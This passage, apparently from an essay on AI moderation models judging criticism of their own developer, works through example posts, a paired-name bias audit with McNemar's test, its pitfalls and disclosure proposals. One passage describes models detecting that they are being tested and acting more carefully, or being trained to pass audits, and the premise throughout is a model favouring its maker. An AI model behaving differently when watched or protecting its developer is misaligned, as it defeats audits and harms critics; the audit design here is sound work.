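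Publishing elsewhere may not help much if the people she wants to reach are all on Facebook. A company could also technically satisfy this rule by writing "we may limit any content at our discretion", which would tell users almost nothing. The EU's DSA requires platforms to apply their terms with due regard to users' freedom of expression, so an open ban on criticism might be unlawful there. If X was protecting its owner when it refused to run the *Musk* advertisements, the refusal would fail even this permissive rule unless X said so.

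### Testing the rules on three posts

Suppose Meta's model has to judge three Facebook posts. In the first, a nurse writes, "Meta is a parasite on public life and I hope it goes bust." In the second, her colleague falsely claims that Meta sold patients' private messages to the health ministry. In the third, a stranger names a Meta employee in Dublin and suggests that somebody wait outside her office with a hammer.

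| Rule | Harsh opinion | False allegation | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Stays up | Same result as for a false claim about Google | Comes down |
| Leniency | Stays up | Usually stays up | Comes down, if threats are exempt from leniency |
| Outside review | Stays up | Stays up until the reviewer decides | Comes down at once, with a review afterwards |
| Open curation | Meta's choice | Meta's choice | Meta's choice, within the law |

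The nurse's opinion is the easy case. Meta could remove it only under open curation, which would require Meta to admit publicly that it removes such opinions.

The allegation is much harder to judge, because the model cannot know whether Meta sold the messages. Meta has the relevant records, and the model may have learned Meta's denials in training. If Meta's own model rules the claim false, other people learn very little about whether it is true. A true allegation can look just as doubtful at first. In May 2013, a post claiming that Facebook was supplying user data to the NSA through a secret programme would have had no public evidence to support it, but the Snowden documents supported it a month later.

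Equal treatment is therefore not quite enough for allegations. Meta can answer a false claim about itself better than anyone else can, so it can usually leave the post up and publish a reply underneath in its own name. If the claim does serious damage, Meta can sue for defamation, and a court will examine the evidence. A platform's policy may still call for removal, for example if a false claim is about to provoke violence, but someone outside the company should then check the decision.

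A moderation model should remove a threat against a Meta employee, as any decent company's rules would require. She should not get less protection than a nurse or a minister because she works for Meta, and leniency would put her at risk to protect the company's reputation for fairness. The model still has to distinguish a threat to a person from a metaphor about a company, such as "Take a hammer to Meta," which probably means breaking it up.

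A platform could reasonably combine the rules. It would apply the same standard to threats and the publication of private details, whoever the target is. It would be lenient toward opinions and allegations about the company, and an outsider would have to approve any removal. It would limit open curation to advertisements and other paid promotion, where a refusal reduces the critic's audience but leaves the post up. The same combination would work for criticism of owners and executives if the leniency covered their public conduct but not their families or homes. If the model comes from an outside supplier, a second supplier could review the removals.

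### Working a paired-name test

Suppose researchers run a paired-name test on 1,000 critical posts that human reviewers agree break no rule, whichever company they name. The model judges each post once with the developer's name and once with a rival's, with these results:

| | Flagged with rival's name | Not flagged with rival's name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with developer's name | 60 | 40 | 100 |
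| Not flagged with developer's name | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The model flags 10% of the posts when they name the developer and 7.5% when they name the rival. A critic of the developer is therefore a third more likely than a critic of the rival to have an acceptable post flagged.

The model made the same decision on both versions of 945 posts, so only the other 55 can reveal a bias. If the name made no difference, each of these 55 would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 27 or 28 would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 40 to 15 is from an even one:

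(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

A value of 11.4 or more would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 points.

Using the same posts for both names makes the test much more sensitive. If researchers had found flag rates of 10% and 7.5% in two separate sets of 1,000 posts, the difference would barely have passed the 5% significance threshold, because one set might have contained angrier posts.

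A test of 1,000 typical posts can still miss a small bias. In the earlier example, a model added 0.02 to the score of posts attacking its developer, which changed only 0.15% of decisions, or one or two in 1,000. Even if every changed decision went against the developer's critics, researchers would need six for a statistically significant result at the 5% level, and they would have to test about 4,000 posts to expect that many. They could use fewer posts by choosing ones that score close to the threshold. If the company gave them the scores as well as the decisions, they could look for the added 0.02 directly.

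### How the test can mislead

Changing the company named in a post can change whether the post is true. For example, Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. If researchers replace "Meta" with "Google", the sentence becomes false, and a model that flags only the Google version may be correctly applying a rule against misinformation. A test set with many such posts could make Meta's model look protective of Google, or hide a real bias in favour of Meta. A test set of accusations that are true only of Google would make the model look protective of Meta.

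Opinions avoid most of this problem, because a phrase like "a parasite on public life" can't be fact-checked for either company. For allegations, researchers can invent claims that are equally false and plausible for both. They should also write half the posts about the developer and half about the rival before swapping the names, because a swapped post can sound slightly wrong, or obviously wrong if it complains about Google's Instagram filters.

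Even with well-matched posts, a gap may have causes other than favouritism towards Meta. Meta may attract more real abuse than the rival does, and any model trained on the internet might have learned to associate Meta's name with rule-breaking. Researchers can check this by giving the same posts to a model from a company with no stake in either. If that model flags 32 posts only for Meta and 14 only for the rival, a gap of 1.8 points, then only about 0.7 of the original 2.5 points would suggest that Meta's model was favouring its maker. Using several rivals would also show whether the chosen rival was unusual.

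If researchers make 1,000 posts by slightly varying 20 templates, the model may react to one unlucky phrase fifty times, and McNemar's test would count those reactions as fifty independent pieces of evidence. Using 1,000 different posts is better. Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so researchers should submit some posts twice with the same company name to see how many decisions change anyway. These random changes don't favour either company on average, but they can hide a small bias.

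Models may also detect that they are being tested. A neat set of complaints with "Meta" and "Google" in the same position doesn't look like ordinary Facebook posts, and a model that detects the difference may apply its rules more carefully than usual. The company could also deliberately train the model to pass. To make the test harder to detect, the platform could change the names in real posts and mix them into the moderation system's normal traffic, recording the decisions without applying them. This would also test the model together with its actual instructions. Only the platform can run such a test, but an outside auditor could choose the posts and the date without telling the team that maintains the model.

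### What to publish

For each paired-name test, a company should publish the four numbers in the middle of the table, 60, 40, 15 and 885, so that anyone can recompute the gap and McNemar's statistic. If it reports only "no significant difference", readers can't tell whether it tested just fifty posts, which may be too few to detect a gap. The company should also name the model version, the date, the rivals it used and how it selected the posts, and report every test it ran, including those with embarrassing results. An auditor should announce the plan in advance so that a company cannot run twenty tests and publish only the best one.

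Outsiders need to read the test posts to judge whether the pairs were fair, but once the posts are public, a developer can train its next model on them. An auditor could release each set after use and write a new one for the next test. Real users' posts would need rewording to protect their authors, or the company could show them only to approved researchers.

Platforms should publish any instruction that names a company or a person, along with a dated record of changes. They have a good reason to hide thresholds from spammers, but it is hard to see how a spammer could benefit from learning that a model has no special instructions about Mark Zuckerberg. A public record would let people check Facebook's instructions the way Grok's users checked its prompt.

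Users also need to know who judged their posts. The Oversight Board has called on AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect what their models produce. It also wants them to tell users when the law, company policy or government pressure has influenced a refusal. A platform could also disclose its own conflicts of interest by stating in each removal notice whether the post concerned the platform, its owner or the model's supplier, and whether an outsider approved the decision. The notice should draw on the system's records, because the model's explanation of its decision may be wrong.

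Finally, a platform should regularly report how many posts about itself it removed, demoted and later restored, next to the same figures for posts about comparable companies. Auditors could use a large gap to decide where to look, though it would not prove bias, since people may break more rules when they write about Meta. In Europe, the Commission's database of moderation decisions could help if it had a field for platforms to declare whether each post was about them. Researchers cannot work this out themselves because the database does not include the posts.
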